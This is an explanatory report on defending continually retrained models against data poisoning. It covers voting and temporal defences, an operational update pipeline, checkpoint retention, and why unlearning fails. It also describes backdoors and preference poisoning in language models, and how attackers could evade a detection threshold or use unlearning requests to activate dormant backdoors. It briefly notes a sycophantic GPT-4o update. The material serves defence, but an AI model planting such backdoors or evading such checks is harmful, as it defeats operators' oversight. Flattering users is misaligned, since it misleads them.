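Another approach needs no trusted examples. The operator divides the training data into $k$ separate parts by a fixed rule, trains one model on each part, and returns the answer most models choose. One poisoned example can then influence only one vote. Suppose 50 models vote 35 to 15 that a file is harmless. Adding nine poisoned examples can change at most nine votes, which leaves a majority of at least 26 to 24, so the result stays the same whatever those examples contain.

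The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the defence, but each model learns from only a fraction of the data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, a 2026 study, shows how this can reduce accuracy on Cora-ML, a network of linked scientific papers. When the researchers divided the links into more than about 30 parts, the vote became less accurate than a model that ignored the links. Their improved method generally restored accuracy to 70% to 80%. But when an attacker could poison both labels and links, the researchers could use only about ten parts, and the guarantee hardly covered even one poisoned label or link.

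Because the models vote, the system adapts to a real change only after most of them have learned it. If a model needs 100 examples to learn a new kind of fraud, and the operator divides the data evenly among 20 models, the system needs about 2,000 examples. An attacker needs roughly as many, unless they can predict which model will receive each example. In that case, about 1,100 examples would be enough to sway 11 of the 20 models, which is a majority.

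The ordinary guarantee is also pessimistic, because it treats a model as compromised if it receives even one poisoned example. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead uses the networks' internal workings to calculate the most harm that wrong labels could do.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies voting to language models. Each of 20 models predicts the next token, and the system outputs the most common prediction. The researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data to make OLMo-1B, a small open model, mention a chosen subject in its answers. The table shows how often the attack succeeded at two temperatures. A higher temperature makes the output more random.

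| Planted subject | One model, temperature 0.25 | Vote, temperature 0.25 | One model, temperature 0.8 | Vote, temperature 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 9.1% | 0% | 15.7% | 0% |
| Trump | 35.7% | 1.5% | 47.0% | 1.9% |
| Starbucks | 24.3% | 1.6% | 37.1% | 3.0% |

If the poison was spread evenly, the voting guarantee can't explain this success, because the poison reached all 20 models and the guarantee covers only cases where it reaches a minority. The defence may have worked because each model saw only a twentieth of the poisoned examples, and Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. The test used an existing attack that wasn't designed to win a vote, so the figures may overstate the protection against an attacker who knows about the defence. Running 20 models also takes far more computation than running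 one.

### Limiting poison in time

An attacker who can open many accounts or publish many pages can exceed any limit on the number of poisoned examples. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) therefore limits attacks by time. An attack's earliness is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration is the time between its first and last poisoned example. Within those periods, the attacker may add or remove any amount of data.

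The temporal aggregation defence trains a new model in each period on the data from the last $n$ periods, and the latest $k$ models vote. With monthly models, $n = 1$ and $k = 24$, an attack that began eight months ago can have affected only the eight newest models. If 14 of the 16 older models choose one answer and the other two choose another, the first answer wins by 14 to 10 even if the attacker controls all eight newer votes.

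If a new model is trained each month on the latest $n$ months of data, an attack can affect at most $n - 1$ more models than the number of months it lasts. A six-month attack can affect up to six models if each learns from one month of data, but up to 17 if each learns from 12 months.

Wang and Feizi tested this on the task of sorting 191,939 headlines, published by HuffPost from 2012 to 2017, into 41 categories. With $n = 1$ and $k = 24$, they could guarantee the correct answer for a sizable share of the test headlines against attacks that had begun up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that had lasted up to 6 to 9 months. They calculated these guarantees from clean data, without carrying out an attack. The task was hard, and a single model trained on the latest month was right only 54% of the time.

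The vote slowed learning only mildly on average, but it could slow learning severely after a sudden change. If the correct answer for some headlines changed overnight and all the older models kept giving the old one, the new answer would need 13 months to win a majority of 24 monthly models. With six models, it would need only four months, but so would an attacker's false answer. In Wang and Feizi's data, old examples can greatly reduce accuracy on one topic and improve it on another. For world news, a single model's accuracy fell from 59.0% when it learned from the latest month to 25.6% when it learned from the latest twelve. For travel, it rose from 52.3% to 62.3%, because the extra data helped more than their age hurt.

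An attacker who knows the defence can start earlier, and publishing a few poisoned pages every month for two years would reach every model in the vote. The defence also works only if attackers can't backdate examples. If an attacker buys an expired web domain and replaces an old page, the poison could appear to be years old. An operator can prevent this by recording when the system first saw that exact content and using that date instead of the one printed on the page.

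### When no guarantee is possible

The impossibility result of Hu and Duan is part of a broader analysis of which attacks a continual learner can withstand. They describe a game in which the learner receives $T$ tasks one after another. The attacker may alter the data of $K$ of them, and the average squared size of the change to a task may not exceed a budget $M$. The defender then chooses how strongly the new model must stay close to the old one:

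$$w_t = \arg\min_w \; L_t(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert w - w_{t-1}\rVert^2_{H_t}.$$

Here $L_t$ is the error on the current task, and the matrix $H_t$ sets the penalty for changing each part of the model. The attacker tries to increase the model's error over all tasks so far, and the defender tries to reduce it. A defence succeeds if the gap between the model's error and that of the best possible model approaches zero as the number of tasks grows.

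The result depends on how frequent the attack is, how large its budget is, and whether it shifts the data in a consistent direction or only adds noise that averages to zero. The attack is frequent if $K$ grows in proportion to $T$, and infrequent if $K$ stays below a fixed number. The budget is unbounded if it grows at least as fast as $T$.

| Poisoned tasks | Budget per task | Type of change | Can a defence succeed? |
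|---|---|---|---|
| frequent | bounded | consistent shift | not in general |
| frequent | unbounded | shift or noise | not in general |
| infrequent | unbounded | shift or noise | yes |
| frequent | bounded | noise only | yes |

The proof of the negative result uses a learner much like the running mean. There is a single true value $w^*$, and each task provides one noisy measurement of it. The learner keeps a fraction $c_t$ of its old estimate and takes the rest from the new measurement. If the attacker adds the same amount $\Delta$ to every measurement, the expected error after $T$ tasks is

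$$\Delta + (c_1 c_2 \cdots c_T)\,(w_0 - w^* - \Delta).$$

A learner that keeps adapting eventually forgets its starting point $w_0$, so the product approaches zero and the error approaches $\Delta$. A learner that stops adapting early enough keeps the product above zero, but it keeps part of its initial error even when there is no attack. For example, suppose the true value is 10, the learner starts at 0 and the attacker adds 2. With $c_t = 0.9$, the estimate reaches about 11.9 after 50 tasks. If the learner stops adapting when the product is 0.5, the estimate ends at 6 under attack and at 5 without one.

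In this proof, the attacker poisons every task, so the data look the same as they would if the true value were 12, and no learner of any kind could tell the difference. The proof is less informative about an attacker who poisons, say, a tenth of the tasks. A learner that stored all the measurements and took their median would stay close to the true value in that case, but it is outside the class of methods that Hu and Duan study.

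Large noise makes the learner fail for a different reason. Averaging over $T$ tasks divides the noise variance by $T$ at best. If the attacker's budget also grows in proportion to $T$, the noise never averages out.

### What the defence achieves otherwise

If the attacker poisons only a fixed number of tasks, the defender can look for unusually large updates. But a large update may come from a poisoned task or from a clean task that corrects earlier poison. Hu and Duan solve this by combining two consecutive updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them. In the running-mean example with a constant $c$, the calculation is short:

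$$(w_t - w_{t-1}) - c\,(w_{t-1} - w_{t-2}) = (1-c)(y_t - y_{t-1}),$$

where $y_t$ is the measurement from task $t$. The score therefore depends only on how much the two latest tasks differ. If it is too high, the defender discards both updates and returns to the version before them. Pawlak and colleagues' defence likewise restores earlier weights when an update looks suspicious.

With this check, the excess error is at most proportional to $K^2/T$, where $K$ is the number of poisoned tasks and $T$ is the total number of tasks. Doubling the number of poisoned tasks therefore quadruples the limit if the total stays the same. Hu and Duan prove this for linear models when a single solution is correct for all tasks and the attacker changes only the labels.

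When an attacker adds bounded noise to many tasks, the defender strengthens the penalty for changing the parts of the model that the noise would move most. Discarding all of those tasks would leave nothing to learn from. Hu and Duan prove that, in a simplified case, the error falls faster with this method than with the usual penalty, which resembles elastic weight consolidation (EWC).

They also tested the consecutive-update check on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each divided into 100 tasks of 500 images, and poisoned ten tasks. The check detected every attack on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack, while plain EWC improved more slowly. But the attack was crude, since on CIFAR-100 it added 10 to each of the 768 numbers that described an image.

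A more careful attacker could probably evade the check as the researchers implemented it. It raised an alarm when a task's score exceeded 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores. An attacker who kept each score at 2.4 times that average could raise the score more than tenfold in six tasks, because every accepted task raises the average. This is another boiling-frog attack. The threshold in the proof doesn't have this weakness because it isn't based on a moving average of past scores, but the defender has to know how noisy the clean data are to calculate it.

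A real and lasting change would also trigger the check. The learner would lose two tasks and then resume learning, since later tasks would again resemble each other. That is a small loss for the added robustness, but a lasting attack would eventually pass the check in the same way.

The theory covers only learners that limit change with a penalty, not those that use replay, voting or regular retraining on all the data. Hu and Duan name replay as a subject for future work, and their experiments suggest that it would need a separate analysis. With ten poisoned tasks, iCaRL, which replays stored examples, did better than EWC because its clean examples limited how far the attacker could move it, but it did worse when the attacker added noise to many tasks. The theory's guarantee also covers only error on ordinary data, so a model could meet it and still contain a backdoor.

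## How should such a system be monitored, updated and repaired?

A robust training algorithm protects only one step of an update. The operator also controls which data the model trains on, which version users get, and what is kept for repairs if an attack succeeds. For example, a mail service with 10 million users might update its spam filter every night from about 100,000 user reports marking messages as spam or legitimate.

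### One update, step by step

The service first records where each report came from. The NSA and its partner agencies recommend a signed ledger that accepts additions but no changes. Anyone who revises the data should sign the revision, and the operator should stop a training run if the database fails its signature check. This makes it hard for an intruder to alter stored data unnoticed, which the attack on world models requires. The ledger doesn't stop false reports from a real account, but once the service identifies such an account, it can find everything else the account contributed.

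Data from the web need a further check, because a page can change after its address is added to a dataset. The agencies estimate that an attacker could often buy enough expired domains to poison such a dataset for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. They advise dataset publishers to attach a digital fingerprint to every item, and developers to discard any download that doesn't match. This stops an attacker who buys an expired domain, but not one who poisoned the page before the publisher took the fingerprint.

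Next, the service limits how many reports it accepts from one source. With a limit of 20 per account each night, an attacker who wants to supply 5% of the reports needs 250 accounts. This hinders small groups that flood a system with feedback, as spammers tried to do with Gmail. The limit fails if attackers can easily get many accounts, so the service should also limit reports by something harder to get in bulk, such as a phone number. For web data, the agencies suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites. The attacker then has to control many sites, but the developer also loses correct information that only a few sites carry.

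Limiting an attacker's share of the training data doesn't stop attacks that need only a fixed number of examples, such as Souly and colleagues' 250-document backdoor. The agencies' advice to outnumber a few poisoned examples with clean data is therefore a weak defence against such backdoors.

The service then holds the reports for seven days before training on them, which gives it time to close fraudulent accounts and delete their reports. The delay hinders attacks that rely on speed. Wikipedia, for example, releases copies of its content twice a month at known times, so someone can insert false text just before a copy is made and have it captured before an editor removes it. The agencies recommend freezing edits until reviewers have checked them, or copying the pages in random order. They concede that reviewers may miss subtle changes that look valid but affect a model. Waiting also delays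 the filter's learning, so a spam campaign that lasts five days is over before the filter trains on the first report about it.

Training produces a candidate filter, which classifies the same incoming mail as the live filter, but only the live filter's decisions take effect. Suppose the two normally disagree on 20,000 messages a night, but tonight they disagree on 30,000. If most of the extra disagreements concern a single sender, an analyst should look at the reports about that sender. This comparison keeps a sudden collapse, like the one in Pang and colleagues' attack, from reaching users. It misses a boiling-frog attack, because the live filter already contains all the earlier steps and the candidate adds only one more.

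The candidate must then pass a test on a trusted reference set. The agencies say verification is necessary whenever new data or user feedback enter the model, which for this filter means every night. The test should measure accuracy separately for each group of messages, which would reveal an attack that barely changes overall accuracy. Suppose the set contains 10,000 messages, of which 100 are invoices from small suppliers. If accuracy on the invoices falls from 95% to 55%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points.

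Small groups also cause false alarms. With 100 messages and a true accuracy of 95%, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. If the service tests 50 such groups every night, using new messages each time, and reacts whenever one falls two standard deviations below normal, it will have about one false alarm a night on average.

The service should also compare the candidate with much older versions. If each update lowers accuracy on invoices by 0.2 points and the service tolerates a loss of 1 point per update, every update passes, yet after 60 nights the loss is 12 points. A comparison with last month's version would show a loss of 6 points. The reference messages for this comparison also have to be recent. The test still misses backdoors whose trigger doesn't appear in those messages, and attacks on a recipient whose mail they don't include.

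If the candidate passes, the service gives it to 1% of users first. This limits the damage from faults that the reference set didn't cover, if they are common enough to show up in the trial. A fault that affects one user in 10,000 each day will hit about ten of the 100,000 people in the trial on the first day. A fault that affects one in a million has only a 10% chance of hitting any of them that day. An attacker with a dormant backdoor can wait until everybody has the new version. People in a trial may also like a harmful change, as they did with OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update.

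Finally, the service saves the new version as a checkpoint, signs it and stores a list of the data used to train it. As with the world models, the signature exposes overwritten parameters but not poisoned training data.

### When no clean version remains

Suppose the service saves a checkpoint every night and deletes each one after 30 days. Poisoned reports enter its training data on day 1, and the service notices the failure on day 60.

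| Day | Event | Clean checkpoints left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The service saves the last clean filter | 30 |
| 1 | Poisoned reports enter the training | 29 |
| 30 | The service deletes the checkpoint from day 0 | 0 |
| 60 | The service notices the failure | 0 |

On day 60, the oldest checkpoint is from day 31, so the service has no clean checkpoint to restore. Let $D$ be the number of days between the first poisoned update and its discovery, and $s$ the number of days between checkpoints. The last clean checkpoint can be up to $D + s$ days old at discovery, so the service has to keep checkpoints for longer than that. In the example, $D$ is 59 and $s$ is 1, which gives 60 days. With weekly checkpoints, it would be 66. The service should suspend automatic deletion as soon as it notices a failure, because otherwise it has to keep checkpoints for the length of the investigation as well.

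Nobody knows $D$ in advance, and for a dormant backdoor it could be years. The service can cover long delays with little storage by thinning out its older checkpoints. Keeping daily checkpoints for the last 30 days and monthly ones for five years means storing only about 90. In the example, the service would then have a clean version from at most about a month before day 1.

The service has to keep its data slightly longer than its checkpoints. To rebuild the filter, it needs all the reports it has trained on since the clean checkpoint, together with their origins. Because of the holding period, these reports were already $h$ days old when the filter learned from them, so keeping them for $D + s + h$ days is enough. That is 67 days in the example, or 96 with the thinned-out checkpoints, where $s$ is about 30. Reports contain private mail, so storing them longer increases the harm from a leak.

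The service still has to find out when the attack began. Once it knows which messages the filter gets wrong, it can test old checkpoints on them. If the failure persisted after it first appeared, the service can start with the middle checkpoint and halve the remaining range with each test, so 60 checkpoints take about six tests. This identifies the day the failure became visible, which in a boiling-frog or accumulative attack may be long after the first poisoned report. The service should therefore trace the reports behind the failure to their accounts and choose a checkpoint from before those accounts first contributed.

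Rolling back also discards what the filter learned from genuine reports. The filter learned from 6 million reports in 60 nights. If the attacker sent 0.1% of them, the service loses 999 genuine reports for every malicious one. If changes in spam make an unchanged filter lose 0.05 points of accuracy a day, the version from day 0 is 3 points less accurate on current mail than an up-to-date clean filter would be. That may be acceptable for a few days while the service repeats the 60 updates without the attacker's reports, which takes two and a half days if each update takes an hour.

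Even the genuine reports from those 60 days may be skewed, because users seldom check the junk folder and so report too few of the legitimate messages that the poisoned filter blocked. To correct for this, the service could have people label a random sample of blocked mail.

### Retraining without the suspect data

Without a clean checkpoint, the service can train a new filter from scratch and leave out the suspect data. This removes all the poison only if the service has identified all of it. In experiments in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), an attacker manipulated 1% of the training data, and retraining failed to remove the harm even when the defender knew 80% of the manipulated examples. In a dataset of 50,000 examples, that would leave 100 of the 500 poisoned ones. Schoepf and Foster (2024) likewise stress in *Potion* that the remaining poison can plant the backdoor again in the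 new model.

Another method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, weakens the parameters that matter much more for the known poisoned examples than for the rest of the data. It uses the same Fisher measure of importance as elastic weight consolidation. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, it removed a BadNets backdoor even though the defender knew only 10% of the poisoned examples. A likely reason is that all examples with the same trigger rely on the same parameters, so weakening those parameters disables the backdoor for all of them. The method can also damage the model. Schoepf and Foster report that it lowered accuracy by 5.68% on average, compared with 1.41% for their improved version.

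An operator who can't find all the poison is safer leaving out everything from a suspect source or period than removing only the examples that look wrong. This discards more genuine data, but with records of each example's origin, the operator loses less than in a full rollback.

### Does unlearning remove the poison?

Selective Synaptic Dampening is a form of machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain examples. Researchers developed such methods mainly to protect privacy, because retraining a large model after every request to delete data would cost too much.

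*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods for removing the effects of poisoned data without full retraining. The tests used an image classifier and GPT-2, a small language model with 355 million parameters. Conditions were generous, since each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and could use up to a tenth of the computing power of the original training. No method removed all types of poison as well as retraining did.

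The methods worked best against poison that lowers overall accuracy. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ten passes through the data. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on clean data and to differ from them on poisoned data. Gradient ascent reverses the training steps for the poisoned examples.

| Repair | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
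|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Further training on clean data | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
| New training of the last layers only | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Full retraining | 89.24% | 89.24% | 89.24% |

Further training on clean data, the simplest method, recovered 80% to 87% of the lost accuracy. Two of the other methods did more damage than the poison. (Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB failed completely against this kind of poison, which doesn't fit their own figures.)

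Targeted poison was harder to remove. Further training on clean data typically left it in place, even though overall accuracy was close to that of a retrained model. An operator who checks only accuracy would conclude that the repair had worked. Gradient ascent weakened targeted poison in the image classifier but not in GPT-2, so success with one model doesn't reliably predict success with another.

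Pawelczyk and colleagues also developed a test for traces that training examples leave in a model without affecting its accuracy. They added random noise to 1.5% of the training examples and kept a copy of the noise. If a model has learned from a noisy example, its error is sensitive to changes in the input in the direction of that noise. A standard privacy test suggested that most removal methods had removed the examples, but the noise test found traces after every method.

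Experiments with simpler models suggested two reasons. Poisoned examples moved the parameters farther than the same number of clean ones, so undoing their effect takes more computation. They also moved the parameters in directions that training on clean data hardly affects. This would explain why training on clean data can restore general accuracy while leaving a backdoor intact.

Later work has not overturned this result. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark that also assumes the operator has identified the poison, found that how well unlearning worked varied widely with the type and setting of the attack. One method preserved the network's accuracy when it removed 2,500 mislabelled images, but not 5,000. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely researchers use the term "unlearning", concludes that existing methods often fail to remove poisoned behaviour. It bases this on Pawelczyk and colleagues'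 experiments, so it isn't independent confirmation.

A more promising approach uses old checkpoints. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, take a checkpoint $\theta_0$ from before the bad data arrived and train it on those data alone, which gives $\theta_1$. The difference between the two estimates what the bad data did to the parameters. They then subtract this difference from the current model:

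$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{current}} - \alpha\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a parameter was 0.50 in the checkpoint, rises to 0.58 after training on the bad data, and is 0.90 today. With $\alpha = 1$, the repaired value is 0.82. The model keeps most of what it has learned since the checkpoint, which a rollback would discard.

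Rezaei and colleagues tested this on language models they had trained on false statements about well-known people and things. This training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on questions about those subjects from 64.80% to 44.31%. The checkpoint method raised it to 63.95%, while the best of five other methods reached 49.19%. With OLMo-2-7B, accuracy was 37.60% before the repair and 49.76% in a model that had never seen the false statements. A checkpoint from just before the bad data raised it to 47.80%, and even one from about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier raised it to 45.67%. In a separate test, a checkpoint saved after the model had seen the unwanted data worked less well.

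These results support keeping a few old checkpoints for a long time. In the mail example, deleting every checkpoint after 30 days rules out this repair as well as a rollback. The method also requires a list of the bad data, and Rezaei and colleagues didn't test it on backdoors.

Attackers can exploit unlearning itself. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes an attack that adds the trigger to two groups of examples, one from the class the attacker wants the model to choose and one of correctly labelled examples from elsewhere. The model learns conflicting associations with the trigger from the two groups, so the backdoor stays inactive. The attacker then asks the operator to delete the second group, and unlearning it removes the conflict and activates the backdoor. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) describes a backdoor designed to disappear through unlearning after the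 attacker has used it, which would destroy evidence. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that poisoned data can also make unlearning slow and computationally demanding.

The operator should run the same tests after unlearning as after any other update, including tests for the known failure. It should also log deletion requests in the origin records, because several requests from related accounts may be part of an attack. For a dangerous backdoor, the evidence favours retraining without any data from the suspect sources, even if unlearning is used as a temporary repair.

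### What official texts ask

The EU's AI Act is binding law. The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the Act's rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide on jobs or credit. A spam filter would not normally count as high-risk. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, its developer must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The Act also requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. It defines model poisoning as the manipulation of pretrained components, which is narrower than the meaning used in most research.

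Slow manufactured drift can fall under both paragraphs, but neither mentions it. An attacker can use a feedback loop to spread poison, but *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses feedback loops as a cause of distribution shift under non-adversarial robustness, separately from attacks. The security paragraph covers poisoning at any speed, but it doesn't specify how a developer should test for the slow kind. It also refers to "unauthorised third parties", so it may not cover users whom the service has invited to give feedback.

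None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, for example in employment, education and law enforcement.
- 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products, including medical devices.
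- 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

A system on the market before the rules start to apply to it can remain exempt until its design changes significantly. It isn't obvious how this applies to a system that changes a little every night but may never change significantly at any one time. The European Union left the wording of Article 15 unchanged, but under the Omnibus, systems that meet certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

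The joint guidance from the NSA and its partners covers poisoning and drift in detail but separately. Its rule that gradual change probably means natural drift can lead an operator to mistake slow, deliberately induced drift for the natural kind. The guidance also recommends verification after every addition of data or feedback, which is more useful here, provided the operator compares each version with much older ones.

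NIST's current taxonomy of attacks and defences (Vassilev and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to describing deliberately induced drift, because it includes the poisoning of industrial detectors during retraining. The taxonomy is voluntary, so it doesn't require anyone to guard against this.

In the United States, medical device manufacturers can agree on future updates with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance. Once the FDA authorises a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can make the listed updates without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Some other changes still require a new submission. A plan has three parts: the intended changes; the method for developing, validating and introducing them; and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control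 plan*). The requirement for FDA authorisation comes from law, but guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities", according to an FDA statement quoted by the law firm Knobbe Martens.

None of the three parts is specifically about attacks, and an update can follow the plan exactly and still learn from poisoned data. Whether a plan would catch slow poisoning depends on which version each update is compared with. If each update may lower a device's sensitivity by up to half a point from the previous version, ten updates can lower it by five points without breaking the rule. If the limit instead applies to the difference from the version the FDA originally authorised, the total loss can't exceed half a point on the cases tested.
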